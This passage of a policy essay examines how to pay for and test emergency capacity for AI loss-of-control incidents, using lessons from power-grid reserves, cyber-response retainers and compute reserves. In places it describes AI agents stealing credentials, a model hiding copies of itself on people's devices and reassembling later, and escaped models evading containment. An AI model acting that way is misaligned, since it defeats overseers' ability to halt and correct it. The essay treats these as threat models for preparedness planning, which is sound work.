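An owner therefore had about twice as much reason to keep the plant running in Texas as in PJM, and perhaps more, since PJM's price would not have stayed at its maximum for 70 hours. A Texas owner who had sold nothing in advance would only miss out on a profit, while a PJM owner would owe money.

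Aagaard and Kleit estimate that a capacity market would have given Texas about 4,300 megawatts of extra capacity, but the state was short by 13,000 to 20,000 megawatts on the worst two days.

### What the two storms can show

Texas had blackouts and PJM did not, but that is weak evidence for capacity markets. The Texas emergency lasted much longer. PJM had more spare plants, partly because it buys enough for the summer peak and usually needs less in winter. It could also import power from New York, while Texas has few connections to other grids.

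FERC reported that nearly 80 percent of the units that failed during Winter Storm Elliott in 2022 did so at temperatures above the minimum operating temperature their owners had documented, almost the same share as in the freezing failures of 2021. Power Magazine reported nearly 40 percent more unplanned outages across the whole region than in 2021. Some of the hardest-hit utilities in 2022 used neither scarcity pricing nor a capacity market.

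The storms suggest that a capacity market can buy a useful surplus, but that neither design had made owners prepare properly for severe cold. They can't show that stronger incentives would fail. Mays and Macey argue that regulators have never imposed penalties large enough for a fair test, so nobody knows whether such penalties would have led owners to secure better gas supplies or store a second fuel. During Elliott, plants that could switch fuels lost 5.6 percent of their capacity to fuel problems, compared with 33.9 percent for gas plants without guaranteed deliveries.

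### Why average reliability misleads

If penalties are weak, the buyer depends more on accreditation, the rule for how much of each plant's capacity counts as dependable. A plant's average reliability is a reasonable guide if plants break down independently, because a few are always out of service while the rest keep running, but not if failures are correlated, meaning that many plants fail at once from a common cause.

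Suppose a group of gas plants runs at 96 percent of its capacity in 990 of the winter's 1,000 hours. In the ten coldest hours, frozen pipes reduce that to 60 percent. The average is still 95.6 percent. A grid that needs 1,000 megawatts and relies on the average will buy 1,046 megawatts of these plants, but will get only 628 in the coldest hours. It would need to buy 1,667 megawatts to get 1,000 in those hours.

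Mays and Macey show that correlated failures cause shortages even when no hour is colder than any other. In their example, a grid has 100 megawatts of demand and ten groups of plants. Each group fails as a whole 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. To keep shortages within 2.4 hours a year, the grid needs 200 megawatts of these plants. In the worst 2.4 hours, 44 percent of the fleet is working on average, so a plant that works 90 percent of the time should count for 44 percent of its capacity.

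Overrating an unreliable plant can drive better plants out of the market. In the same example, a perfectly reliable plant costs $87,600 a year per megawatt, and an unreliable one costs $45,000. Rated at 44 percent, the unreliable plant costs about $102,000 per dependable megawatt, so the reliable plant is cheaper. If the grid operator rates the unreliable plant at 60 percent, it appears to cost only $75,000 and wins the auction. The operator then buys 167 megawatts of unreliable plants when it needs 200.

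PJM's studies had assumed that the greatest risk came at peak demand, usually in summer. After Winter Storm Elliott, PA Environment Daily (2023) reported a recommendation to count gas plants at 63 to 76 percent of their capacity in winter, compared with 95 percent in summer. PJM has since adopted the accreditation method that produced the 22 percent average discount in its July 2026 auction.

Accreditation will probably always be disputed. Owners earn more from a high rating, and customers may not want to pay for protection against something they haven't recently experienced. Severe shortages are also rare, so planners have few hours of real data for working out the right rating.

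### When the supplier can go bankrupt

A penalty can't take more from a company than it has. Suppose a company worth $30 million would owe $100 million if its plant failed in a severe freeze. The chance of such a freeze is 10 percent a year, and protecting the plant would cost $5 million a year. If the company could pay the whole penalty, protection would save it an average of $10 million a year. But however large the penalty is, the company can lose only $30 million before it goes bankrupt, so protection saves it an average of only $3 million a year, which is less than protection costs.

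Some of PJM's suppliers failed to pay their penalties for Winter Storm Elliott. The unpaid share of each month's penalties rose from 6.7 percent in June 2023 to 8.5 percent in July (PJM, 2023). By then one generator had filed for bankruptcy.

A grid operator could require suppliers to deposit money to cover possible penalties. Mays and Macey warn that if only a few large companies could afford the deposit, those companies might gain the power to raise prices. PJM's market monitor proposed abolishing the penalties and relying on each plant's accreditation rating instead. But an owner decides how much fuel to store after the plant is rated, and without a penalty may store less than the rating assumed. Mays and Macey think some combination of penalties and accreditation may be necessary.

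For AI, a buyer could hold back part of the fee until the supplier passes a test. If a response team's fee is $80 million a year, the buyer could hold back $20 million and release $5 million after each of four successful drills. The team could not escape this loss through bankruptcy, because the buyer would already have the money. The team would also risk losing some of its fee every year, instead of one enormous penalty that might never come. This is an inference from the electricity experience, not an existing scheme.

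The amount withheld would have to be large enough to matter to the provider. PJM called on its ten-minute reserves about once every 22 days in 2021, so their owners had regular practice. Yet from October 2022, even outside the storm, the reserves delivered only about half of what PJM had assigned to them. An owner who failed to deliver had to refund some of the payment for standing by, but that payment had usually been close to zero.

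### Testing AI responders

Before Winter Storm Elliott, PJM had several reasons to think its plants were ready, but most came from owners' own reports or from exercises that did not require anyone to start a plant.

| What PJM had before the storm | What happened | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation from 99 percent of plant owners that they had completed a winter checklist | Nearly a quarter of capacity failed | A company's statement that it can stop its models |
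| An emergency drill in November, with details of the scenario sent out beforehand | PJM avoided blackouts, but the drill had not tested the plants | A tabletop exercise |
| An optional trial run for plants that had been idle | 70.5 percent of units that had not run for four weeks failed | A surprise drill or a timed halt test |
| Owners' own reports of what each plant could do | PJM had less than an hour's notice, or none, of 92 percent of failures | A company's own records, without an independent audit |

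The failure rate among idle plants is a reason to worry about any standby capacity, although some of those plants may have been idle because they were old or unreliable. PJM thought the trial run should perhaps become compulsory. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024) describes the changes PJM completed before the next winter, which dealt with communication, information sharing, scheduling and performance.

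In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary emergency. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the US security think tank CNAS, recommends holding these exercises regularly with government, companies and nonprofits. They are cheap and suited to testing for failures of judgement like the one at OpenAI in June 2026, but they can't show whether the halt control works. An exercise could give the same ambiguous alert to several teams and record who asks for a halt, who has the authority to order one, and how long the decision takes.

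A timed halt test would show whether the shutdown capacity that was paid for works when called on. An auditor could start 20 harmless jobs across a company's computers, including some jobs missing from its list of running models, and then order a shutdown without warning. If staff stop 17 within an hour, the success rate is 85 percent. But the three they missed may matter more than the rest, because one copy of a model left running could continue an attack, so the auditor should report how long it took to stop the last job.

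For response teams, the closest test is a surprise call at an inconvenient time. Winter Storm Elliott arrived on a holiday weekend, when fuel was harder to buy because fewer people were trading gas. A drill could begin at night or on a public holiday and require the team to enter the affected company's systems, not just answer the phone.

Drills provide less evidence than they may seem to. If a team has passed *n* surprise drills in a row, its true failure rate could still, with 95 percent confidence, be as high as

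1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A team that has passed four drills a year for three years could still have a failure rate as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 5 percent of the time would take 59 successes in a row. A buyer can't run that many full-scale drills, so it would have to test smaller parts more often, such as whether the team's passwords work. The calculation also assumes that drills resemble the emergency. Fifty-nine successes against ordinary break-ins would be weak evidence that the team could handle an escaped model, just as a plant's summer record was weak evidence of how it would perform in a freeze.

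Someone independent should also check the records. After Elliott, plant owners filed nearly 300 new outage reports, covering more than 21,000 megawatts. PJM and the market monitor had found that two of PJM's databases differed by 5,000 to 10,000 megawatts. An auditor of AI drills should therefore take the times from the company's computer logs instead of asking staff for a summary.

### What could disable the responders too

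Plant owners could not defend themselves individually against a shortage that affected every gas customer. Local gas companies also had the right to cut off power plants in order to keep homes heated. AI responders may depend on shared suppliers in much the same way:

- **Shared cloud.** A response team may keep its tools, messages and records with the same cloud provider as the system it has to stop. An attack on that provider, or an order to shut it down, could disable both.
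- **Shared models.** If responders and attackers use the same model, the responders' copy may have the same fault. METR ran that risk in July 2026. The safeguards on a commercial model can also block every team that relies on it.
- **Shared passwords and networks.** A team that signs in through the affected company's network could be locked out or watched, especially if agents have stolen credentials there, as they did at OpenAI.
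- **Staff of the affected company.** CNAS warns that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. A government that borrows experts from them may find that the people it needs work for the company under investigation, or that their employer needs them at the same time.

These shared weaknesses can make a second supplier much less useful. Suppose that two response teams each fail in 10 percent of emergencies. If they fail independently, both will fail only 1 percent of the time. But if failures at a cloud provider they both use account for 8 of those 10 percentage points, both will fail about 8 percent of the time, which is only slightly better than having one team. The buyer might do better to spend the money on computers for the first team that don't depend on that provider, just as a power plant can store a second fuel in case the first runs out.

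A buyer could build this into accreditation by asking each supplier which cloud, models and staff it depends on, and giving little extra credit to a second supplier that depends on the same ones. The buyer could then check the answers with a drill that cuts off the shared cloud or bans the usual model. Otherwise an auction might favour teams that save money by sharing a cheap provider, just as over-rated plants drove out reliable ones in Mays and Macey's example.

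## Response teams: retainers and state reserves

A buyer has to know what an AI response team will do before deciding how to pay for one. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the work into containment (stopping an AI system from doing more harm), threat neutralisation (getting rid of it) and recovery. Responders who lift containment too early may have to start again. Gruetzemacher imagines, for example, a model that hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a program that follows the news and reassembles the model once the restrictions ease.

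### The first hours and days

Gruetzemacher gives the steps but no times, so the timetable below is an inference. It starts from OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking an alarm and adds measures that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists for AI providers.

| Time since the alarm | What the team does | What has to exist already |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 minutes | Checks whether the alarm is real and, if in doubt, pauses the activity | Someone on call with the authority to pause it |
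| Rest of the first six hours | Isolates the computers serving the model, revokes access to it, freezes further training and saves the logs | Accounts on the affected systems and a list of running copies |
| Rest of the first day | Traces where the model has been, warns outside victims and goes back to an earlier version known to be safe | Contacts at other companies and a saved version that staff have tested |
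| Days two to five | Searches for hidden copies and replaces stolen passwords | Specialist investigators and evaluation compute |
| Afterwards | Restarts systems in a restricted mode and gives the records to outside reviewers | An agreed test of when it is safe to restart |

The team also has to report to governments while it works. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the deadlines. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting could occupy one of a small team's best investigators in the first week, so the team needs somebody else who can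 write the reports.

A company's team can handle only the mildest of Gruetzemacher's three classes of incident, where responders need to disrupt no more than one data centre. The next class requires cutting off cloud regions or parts of the network, and the worst requires shutting down power. Gruetzemacher expects incidents to jump abruptly from the first class to the second, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. The company's team would then have to hand over to a government within hours, and the government would need people who understood what they were taking over.

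The timetable also assumes that somebody notices the problem early. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system has already gained control of significant resources. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI company. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current models could do.

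### Skills that nobody can hire in time

After an emergency starts, a company can still hire security firms for standard work such as rebuilding damaged networks, although the firms vary in quality. It is much harder to find outside responders who already know how a particular AI company runs its models, have permission to access its systems and have worked with its staff.

Governments are even slower to hire. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took an average of 198 days to bring in a new employee after making an offer, according to a 2022 report cited in Pasternak and Gaiser's *Cybersecurity on Retainer*. Someone offered a job on the first day of an AI emergency would probably start work after it was over.

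Senior officials discovered some of these gaps in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 officials at a time played Cabinet members while criminals used an imaginary AI model, FlowGPT, to launch cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. The imaginary government had publicly backed that developer, which made it awkward to act against the company.

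A government could fill part of this gap cheaply. CNAS recommends that AI companies help CISA update its instructions for responding to incidents and join the planned centre for sharing information about AI threats. Responders would then at least know whom to call, but the buyer would still have to pay to guarantee that someone with the right skills is free.

### Two ways to pay for a team

Under a retainer, the buyer pays a standing fee for the right to call on a provider, usually with a guaranteed response time, and pays separately for any work. The provider's staff work for other clients until they are called. In a strategic reserve, a public body owns or hires the capacity and keeps it out of ordinary use until an emergency.

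In a made-up example, a retainer costs $15 million a year for the right to call 100 responders, plus $1 million for each day they work. A reserve of the same size costs $80 million a year, whether or not anyone uses it. The retainer saves $65 million in a year when no one is called, and the two cost the same if the responders work 65 days in a year.

| What could happen | Retainer | Strategic reserve |
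|---|---|---|
| Years pass without an emergency | The buyer loses a fairly small fee, and the provider has to find other work for its staff | The buyer pays the full cost |
| An emergency lasts for months | The buyer's bill keeps growing | The buyer has already paid most of the bill |
| Several organisations need help at once | The provider may send its staff to another client | The public body decides who gets help first |
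| The team performs badly | The buyer can withhold fees or claim a penalty | The buyer can penalise a hired team, but bears the loss if it owns the team |

The retainer costs less than the reserve, but it is worth little if the responders don't come. In the earlier example, an emergency had a 2 percent chance of occurring each year, and a successful response prevented $10 billion of loss. A reserve that succeeded 90 percent of the time would prevent an average of $180 million of loss a year, $100 million more than it costs. The retainer would cost an average of $15.6 million a year if each emergency lasted 30 days, so it would be the better purchase if it succeeded in at least 58 percent of emergencies.

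A retainer could easily reach 58 percent if emergencies struck one client at a time, but it might not if a single model caused trouble at dozens of companies in the same week. A government could keep a small reserve for the first few days and use retainers to bring in more people, much as a grid operator keeps a few plants ready to start within minutes and others that take longer.

### Cyber response in Europe and the United States

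The EU Cybersecurity Reserve has features of both contracts. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, commits money in advance to private security firms, which help after a major cyberattack. The firms have to pass a check on who owns and controls them. EU member states, EU institutions and some other countries can ask for help. Moldova already had access when the EU admitted Ukraine to the reserve in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026).

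ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* puts the budget at €36 million in a 2025–2027 work programme. One of ENISA's contracts is worth up to €18 million over four years for three firms to cover nine member states, an average of at most €500,000 per country per year. At an assumed €2,000 per expert per day, that would pay for ten experts for five working weeks. This could help a hospital or a port, but a country facing attacks on many organisations would use it up quickly.

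The Reserve has a short record. In ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), its board praised the significant number of services delivered in 2025, but ENISA was still moving from an older support programme to the Reserve that year. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* reports that a 2026 exercise, which simulated attacks on ports and railways, was the first in the Cyber Europe series to test the Reserve. Participants had to follow ENISA's procedures for requesting help, which is useful practice but weak evidence of how fast the firms would arrive or how well they would work.

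Pasternak and Gaiser propose a purer retainer for the United States. The government would pay selected security firms every year to maintain teams that it could send to power companies, hospitals and other important organisations, for months if necessary. The government has few people of its own to send. In the 2021 budget, CISA had 607 positions for cyber operations, of which 181 were in the division that hunts for intruders and responds to incidents. Only some of the people in that division could do response work.

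Pasternak and Gaiser model their cyber teams on a programme that pays shipping companies to make cargo vessels available in a war or national emergency. In 2022 it paid $5.3 million for each of 60 ships, or $318 million in total, and supported the jobs of about 2,400 mariners. An evaluation 13 years after the programme began found that it had increased the number of US-flagged ships and their availability to the military. Pasternak and Gaiser expect cyber teams to cost a fraction of that, because the firms already exist and have no ships to maintain, but don't estimate a price.

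The ship programme and the proposed cyber retainer both draw on industries with plenty of ordinary customers. But few organisations can investigate an advanced AI model that has escaped its developer's control, so an AI retainer might have to pay to train people as well as reserve their time. Its fee would then be closer to the cost of a reserve.

Whoever runs the programme also has to persuade victims to use it. A company may hesitate to let in responders if it thinks the government will use them to investigate it. Pasternak and Gaiser suggest confidentiality rules, releases from liability and limits on what responders can share. AI companies would probably want similar promises, since responders might see a model's weights or research secrets. But a government responding to a dangerous model would need to know what the responders found, so it couldn't promise complete secrecy.

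### When skills fade

The United States tried to keep vaccine factories ready for a pandemic, and the result shows that an idle building may be worth little. In 2012 the government began supporting standby manufacturing sites, including a Baltimore plant run by Emergent BioSolutions, which received about $163 million. In 2020 the government committed another $628 million to Emergent, mostly to reserve space for making COVID-19 vaccines.

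In early 2021 the plant ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine by contaminating them with material from AstraZeneca's, which it was making at the same time. Regulators then found poor hygiene and badly trained staff, and production stopped for more than three months. A congressional investigation concluded in 2022 that the plant's quality failures had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses.

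The government had paid for space and equipment, but the plant had little experience making vaccines at that scale and had to train new workers during the emergency. Officials moved AstraZeneca's vaccine elsewhere and put Johnson & Johnson in charge of production. This allowed the plant to restart in the summer of 2021, but by then other manufacturers had supplied most of the vaccine Americans needed. The government ended its contract with Emergent that November.

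AI response skills might fade even faster, because the models and the software around them change every few months. A team that learned to investigate one generation of models might not know where the next one stores its records or how its agents communicate. The contract would therefore need to cover access to current models between emergencies and time to study them.

Joint exercises are the usual remedy. Pasternak and Gaiser would include retained teams in Cyber Storm, the US government's largest cybersecurity exercise, but it takes place only every two years. If a fifth of a team's members left each year, 36 percent of those who took part in one exercise would leave before the next. Real work on small incidents would provide more practice. A buyer could pay an AI response team to investigate a few of the minor incidents companies already record, and require the same people to stay on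 call for a serious one.

### When daily work takes over

Ordinary work keeps an emergency team's skills fresh, but the team may find it hard to leave that work when an emergency comes. A security firm's regular clients most want its best investigators, and a manager who lends them out for a week may find that the job lasts two months. Nobody notices they are missing until the emergency team needs them.

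The EU deliberately allows the Reserve's experts to do some ordinary work. If expert days that the Reserve has paid for go unused, ENISA can convert them into work on preventing and preparing for incidents (ENISA, 2025). Taxpayers then get something for their money in a quiet year, and the experts may learn how an organisation's systems work before they have to respond to an incident there.

The drawback is that a converted day is no longer available for an emergency. In the example of a country with 250 expert days a year, officials might convert 150 by September and have only 100 left for an attack in October. A contract could prevent this by releasing the days gradually or by letting the country borrow from the next year. It is too early to tell whether the EU's approach leaves enough days for a serious attack.

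The US ship programme handles the same problem with a right of recall. The ships carry ordinary cargo, which keeps their crews in practice, but the owners have agreed to hand the ships over when the government needs them. The 2009 evaluation is evidence that such an arrangement can keep capacity available for years, though it is weaker evidence for AI. A government usually has some warning before it needs to move an army by sea, while an AI response team might have to leave its other work within an hour.

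A reserve of part-time volunteers can have this problem in a less obvious form. In 2021 US senators proposed a pilot reserve of up to 30 civilian cyber experts, who would become temporary federal employees in a serious incident. Pasternak and Gaiser point out that reservists would leave private response teams just when those teams were busiest. If 25 of the 30 would have been fighting the same attack for their employers, calling up the reserve would add only five people to the national effort. CISA's staff would also have to show the reservists what to do when they had no time to spare.

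An AI reserve would be especially prone to this, because many of the people with the right skills work for a few AI companies. A government could recruit some reservists from universities and independent evaluators instead. It could also ask applicants what they would do in an emergency if it didn't call them, and count only those who would be doing something less urgent.

### When companies lean on the reserve

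A public response team can give AI companies a reason to cut their own, since a company that expects the government to rescue it has less reason to pay for overnight on-call staff. If they do, the public pays for a team that replaces private capacity instead of adding to it.

Electricity reserves have this problem because their plants can compete with plants that are supposed to live off market revenue. In 2022, after the Texas storm, ERCOT planned to spend $54 million on gas plants that could switch to oil if their gas ran out. The R Street Institute's *Can resource adequacy be attained without defining what is enough?* reports that this would cover 3,000 to 4,000 megawatts for four months, or $13,500 to $18,000 per megawatt. A new peaking plant in Texas needed about $105,000 per megawatt each year, so adding a second fuel to an existing plant was much cheaper than building another.

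The R Street Institute warned more generally about buying large amounts of backstop capacity. If the grid operator runs this capacity at a low price, other plants earn less, some close, and the operator has to buy more backstop capacity. Running it only when all other supply has been used would avoid this, but officials may find that hard. Peter Lake, then head of the Texas utility commission, said in August 2022 that the grid operator would never "leave a perfectly good generator sitting on the sideline" during a blackout.

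European electricity law has two rules to limit the damage. Grid operators can use a strategic reserve only when they are likely to run out of their normal means of balancing the grid. While the reserve is running, companies that fail to supply the power they promised must pay at least the value of lost load, or a price above the limit on short-term trading if that is higher. Germany also bars plants in its reserve from selling in the ordinary market. It started the reserve in October 2020 with about 1,056 megawatts at €68,000 per megawatt per year, or roughly €72 million a year.

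These rules make relying on the reserve the most expensive choice, which gives companies a reason to arrange their own supply. Severe shortages are too rare to show how well the rules work, and a government could still suspend the rules to protect customers from high prices, much as Texas changed its own in 2021.

A similar charge would be riskier for AI. Suppose a company could save $10 million a year by closing its response team and calling the public one in an emergency, which has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year. The public team would have to charge more than $500 million per emergency to make keeping the private team cheaper on average. A company facing that charge might delay calling for a few days while it tried to solve the problem itself, and the delay could do far more harm than having a smaller private team. A power company can't hide a shortfall because the grid operator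 sees it immediately on its meters.

For AI, the government would probably do better to require each developer to keep a basic team of its own and fine those that don't. This would penalize companies for failing to prepare while keeping it cheap to ask for help. Inspectors could check for compliance before anyone needed the public team. For cyberattacks, Pasternak and Gaiser suggest a gentler version in which large companies pay for the help they receive and smaller ones, which the full cost might ruin, pay only part.

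### When one team has many clients

US oil companies already work under a rule of this kind. Since the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, US law has required operators of tankers and offshore wells to show that they can call on enough private equipment and trained people to deal with a very large spill. It would be wasteful for each company to buy its own, so most sign up with a shared provider. The largest, the Marine Spill Response Corporation, is a nonprofit that oil and shipping companies set up in 1990. These companies pay standing dues, and any company that has a spill pays for the clean-up.

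Sharing works well as long as spills are small or far apart. The response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico required more boats, barriers and skimmers than the region had. More equipment was available on other coasts, but operators there had promised the authorities that it would stay within reach. The government temporarily relaxed those requirements so that providers could move equipment to the Gulf, which left other coasts with less protection during the emergency.

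The disaster also showed that the companies had paid for the wrong capability, since they had arranged to collect oil from the surface when the urgent problem was a leaking well about 1,500 metres down. Later in 2010, four large oil companies announced a $1 billion system for capping such wells, which other companies could join. The system has passed exercises, but the United States has not had another deep-water blowout on that scale to test it.

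Cyber and AI responders could become overcommitted more easily than oil-spill crews, because the same flaw can appear in thousands of organisations on the same day. ComplexDiscovery's *ENISA to Operate EU Cybersecurity Reserve with €36 Million Budget* raises the concern that one attack across the EU could exhaust the Reserve. An AI response firm with 50 investigators might promise ten to each of 20 clients. It could keep every promise for years if the clients' emergencies came at different times. If a widely used model failed at all 20 at once, the firm would need 200 investigators to keep its promises, and 15 clients would get nobody.

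One remedy for the US government is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put national needs ahead of a supplier's other customers. The government could use it to move investigators from a retailer to a hospital, but not to create more of them. Pasternak and Gaiser add that officials would first have to find out which firms had the right skills and decide where to send them, which takes time unless they have done it beforehand. When they wrote, plans for using the law didn't cover cybersecurity services.

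Before signing the contract, a buyer could also ask the provider to disclose how many clients have a claim on the same people, and pay less for a shared team than for an exclusive one. If the firm in the example wanted to serve all 20 clients, the contracts could rank them by how much harm a delay would do, so that the firm couldn't favor the client that paid most. Clients near the bottom of the list would know they needed another provider.

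## Evaluation compute: keeping it free or letting others use it

Chips are easier to share than investigators are. A data centre can often stop an ordinary computing job within minutes and restart it later, so evaluation compute doesn't have to sit idle for years. But its owner has to be able and willing to stop other users' jobs when an emergency comes.

### Why demand and prices jump

METR needed its usage limit raised tenfold for a small inquiry in July 2026. A larger emergency would bring in many more investigators. The developer would want to read its agents' records and rerun what they did. Victims would search their own logs, governments would want an independent opinion, and other AI companies would check whether their models behaved the same way. Most of them would start within a day or two of the alarm.

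Supply can't grow that fast. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the registration statement Anthropic filed before its planned stock sale to show that the company buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips, and that demand has historically exceeded its supply. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes intense competition for more. Anyone who needed thousands of chips tonight would have to outbid somebody already using them, so the price would probably be high. We can't estimate that price from the July incident, because METR's credit was free and Hugging Face used its own machines.

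Shutting down a dangerous model would free the chips it ran on, which might ease the shortage. But those chips could hold evidence or an intruder's software, so investigators might not be able to use them straight away.

### What idle chips cost

Gan reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If the company spent at that rate for a year and held 1 percent of the capacity idle, the cost would be

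$5.56 billion × 4 × 1% = $222 million a year

If other work could run on those chips in the meantime and recovered 80 percent of their value, the cost would fall to about $44 million. The 1 percent and the 80 percent are assumptions, and neither cost figure describes a reserve that Anthropic holds.

| Share of compute held | Fully idle | Other work recovers 30 percent | Other work recovers 80 percent |
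|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $22 million | $16 million | $4 million |
| 1 percent | $222 million | $156 million | $44 million |
| 5 percent | $1.1 billion | $778 million | $222 million |

The cost would also grow with the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year, which implies the expense rose 64 percent from the first quarter to the second. It had quadrupled in the year to June. If it quadrupled again over the following twelve months, holding 1 percent idle would cost about $570 million in that period.

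The expense may understate what the company gives up. Its revenue in the first half was $16.3 billion, and by Gan's reading of the filing, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending. Each dollar spent on compute for them therefore brought in roughly $6.70 or more. If the idle 1 percent could have served customers at that rate, Anthropic would forgo about $1.5 billion of revenue a year. Additional customers would probably pay less than the average one, so the loss is likely to be smaller.

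On the other hand, 1 percent may be more than an investigation needs. METR used about $400,000 of credit in six days. At that rate, a year's use would come to $24 million, or about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's expense. But METR's use was uneven, and a reserve has to cover the busiest hour of an emergency.

### Letting other work use the chips

Pre-emptible use means running ordinary work on reserved chips on condition that the owner can interrupt it at once. Cloud companies have sold computing power on similar terms for years. Amazon normally gives these customers two minutes' warning and Google 30 seconds, and customers get discounts of up to about 90 percent for accepting the risk of interruption. With discounts that deep, recovering 80 percent of the value may be optimistic. But a cloud customer can lose a machine on any day, while an emergency reserve might interrupt its users only a few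 times a year, which should make time on its chips worth more to them.

The owner has to decide beforehand which jobs may use the reserve. Small, independent jobs, such as generating practice data or running routine tests, suit it best. Large training runs are a poor fit because thousands of chips work in step, and removing a few hundred can halt them all. A job that saves its progress every hour loses half an hour of work on average when interrupted. On 8,000 chips at $3 an hour each, that is $12,000, a small price in an emergency. The owner also has to decide who can call for the chips, and that person shouldn't need permission from the team using them.

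**Time to clear.** Stopping the old job is only part of the work. An invented but plausible timetable looks like this:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Warn the users and let their jobs save | 2 |
| Stop the jobs and wipe memory and disks | 10 |
| Start vetted software from a clean copy | 8 |
| Load the investigators' model and check that it works | 10 |

If clearing the chips began when the alarm sounded, they would be ready as OpenAI's 30-minute check for a false alarm ended. False alarms would be affordable. An hour of the 1 percent reserve is worth about $25,000, so clearing it for two hours on each of 40 false alarms a year would cost about $2 million.

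**Security separation.** The displaced work may include AI agents involved in the emergency, and these could steal credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The reserve therefore needs its own accounts, passwords and network, and a way to take control of the chips without the company's usual scheduling software. This separation makes it harder for a company to get the most out of its chips. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which lets managers move chips freely between uses but could also let an intruder move from one use to another.

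An owner can test these arrangements by reclaiming the chips without warning and timing how long it takes to get a vetted model running. A four-hour test every month would use about $1.2 million of the 1 percent reserve's computing time a year, roughly half a percent of the reserve's annual cost.

A mixed arrangement might be safest. If a tenth of the reserve stayed empty and other work used the rest, investigators could start at once while staff cleared the remaining chips. On the same assumptions, that would cost about $62 million a year, $18 million more than sharing all of it.

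### How grids keep reserves for the next few minutes

Grid operators hold operating reserves, which can replace a failed plant's output within minutes. NERC's standard requires an operator to hold at least enough to cover the largest single loss it must plan for, and generally to restore the balance between supply and demand within 15 minutes. The operator then has 90 minutes to rebuild the reserve in case something else fails. An AI company could similarly size its reserve for the largest investigation it expects to support, and set a deadline for replacing any chips that the investigation occupies for weeks.

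Much of a grid's operating reserve comes from plants that are already running. A 500-megawatt plant might sell 450 megawatts and hold back 50. If power sells for $50 per megawatt-hour and costs the plant $30 to make, holding back 50 megawatts costs the owner $1,000 an hour in lost profit. The price of reserves has to cover that loss, so it rises when power sells for more. Similarly, if the rental price of a chip rose from $3 an hour to $6, keeping one free would cost twice as much.

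A grid operator decides how much generating capacity to keep in reserve and pays the plant owners for it. In an AI company, the people who decide whether to keep compute in reserve also gain from using it, and nobody outside the company pays them to leave it idle.

Pre-emptible computing also resembles deals in which businesses agree to cut their electricity use in an emergency. During Winter Storm Elliott, those deals delivered only about a third of the cuts that the grid operator PJM expected. If users of reserved chips gave them up at the same rate, a company counting on 10,000 chips would receive about 3,200. The result should be better for chips because software can stop a job without the user's cooperation, but only if managers don't grant exceptions.

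### How a reserve disappears into daily use

Exceptions are likely because AI companies have more work than chips. Suppose a research team starts running small experiments on the reserve in January and by June is planning a model release around the results. When an alarm comes in October, the team's manager asks for six more hours. The reserve is then no longer available within half an hour, though nobody set out to abolish it.

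The temptation may grow as AI does more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In that model, doubling labour, whether from people or AI systems, makes each extra chip about 1.46 times as valuable for research. An idle chip therefore looks more wasteful every time the company's models improve.

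A company could also mistake ordinary slack for a reserve. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute. They would count three things as idle: spare machines kept running to replace broken ones, equipment that is out of service, and new racks that nobody has started using. Their sample disclosure shows 7 percent idle, an invented figure. Little of this capacity would help in an emergency, because the new racks may not have working software and using the spares would leave the company's other systems exposed to breakdowns.

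A company could protect a reserve by giving its emergency team control of it, barring any project with a deadline from using it, and showing outsiders the results of surprise tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed independent evaluators with access to internal systems. They could run such tests, though Anthropic has not described that as part of their job.

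### Customers or research: Gan's model

Chips set aside for safety have to come from some other use. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI company that divides its compute between capability research (building stronger models), safety research and serving customers. If a regulator wants more compute to go to safety, should it come from serving customers or from capability research?

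The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Gan sets the chance of permanently losing control of AI during that time at 75 percent, a figure he takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present as an estimate. The regulator tries to reduce the risk without delaying any advance by more than 12 months or taking more than a fixed amount of service from customers, equal to about two months of service at the period's average level.

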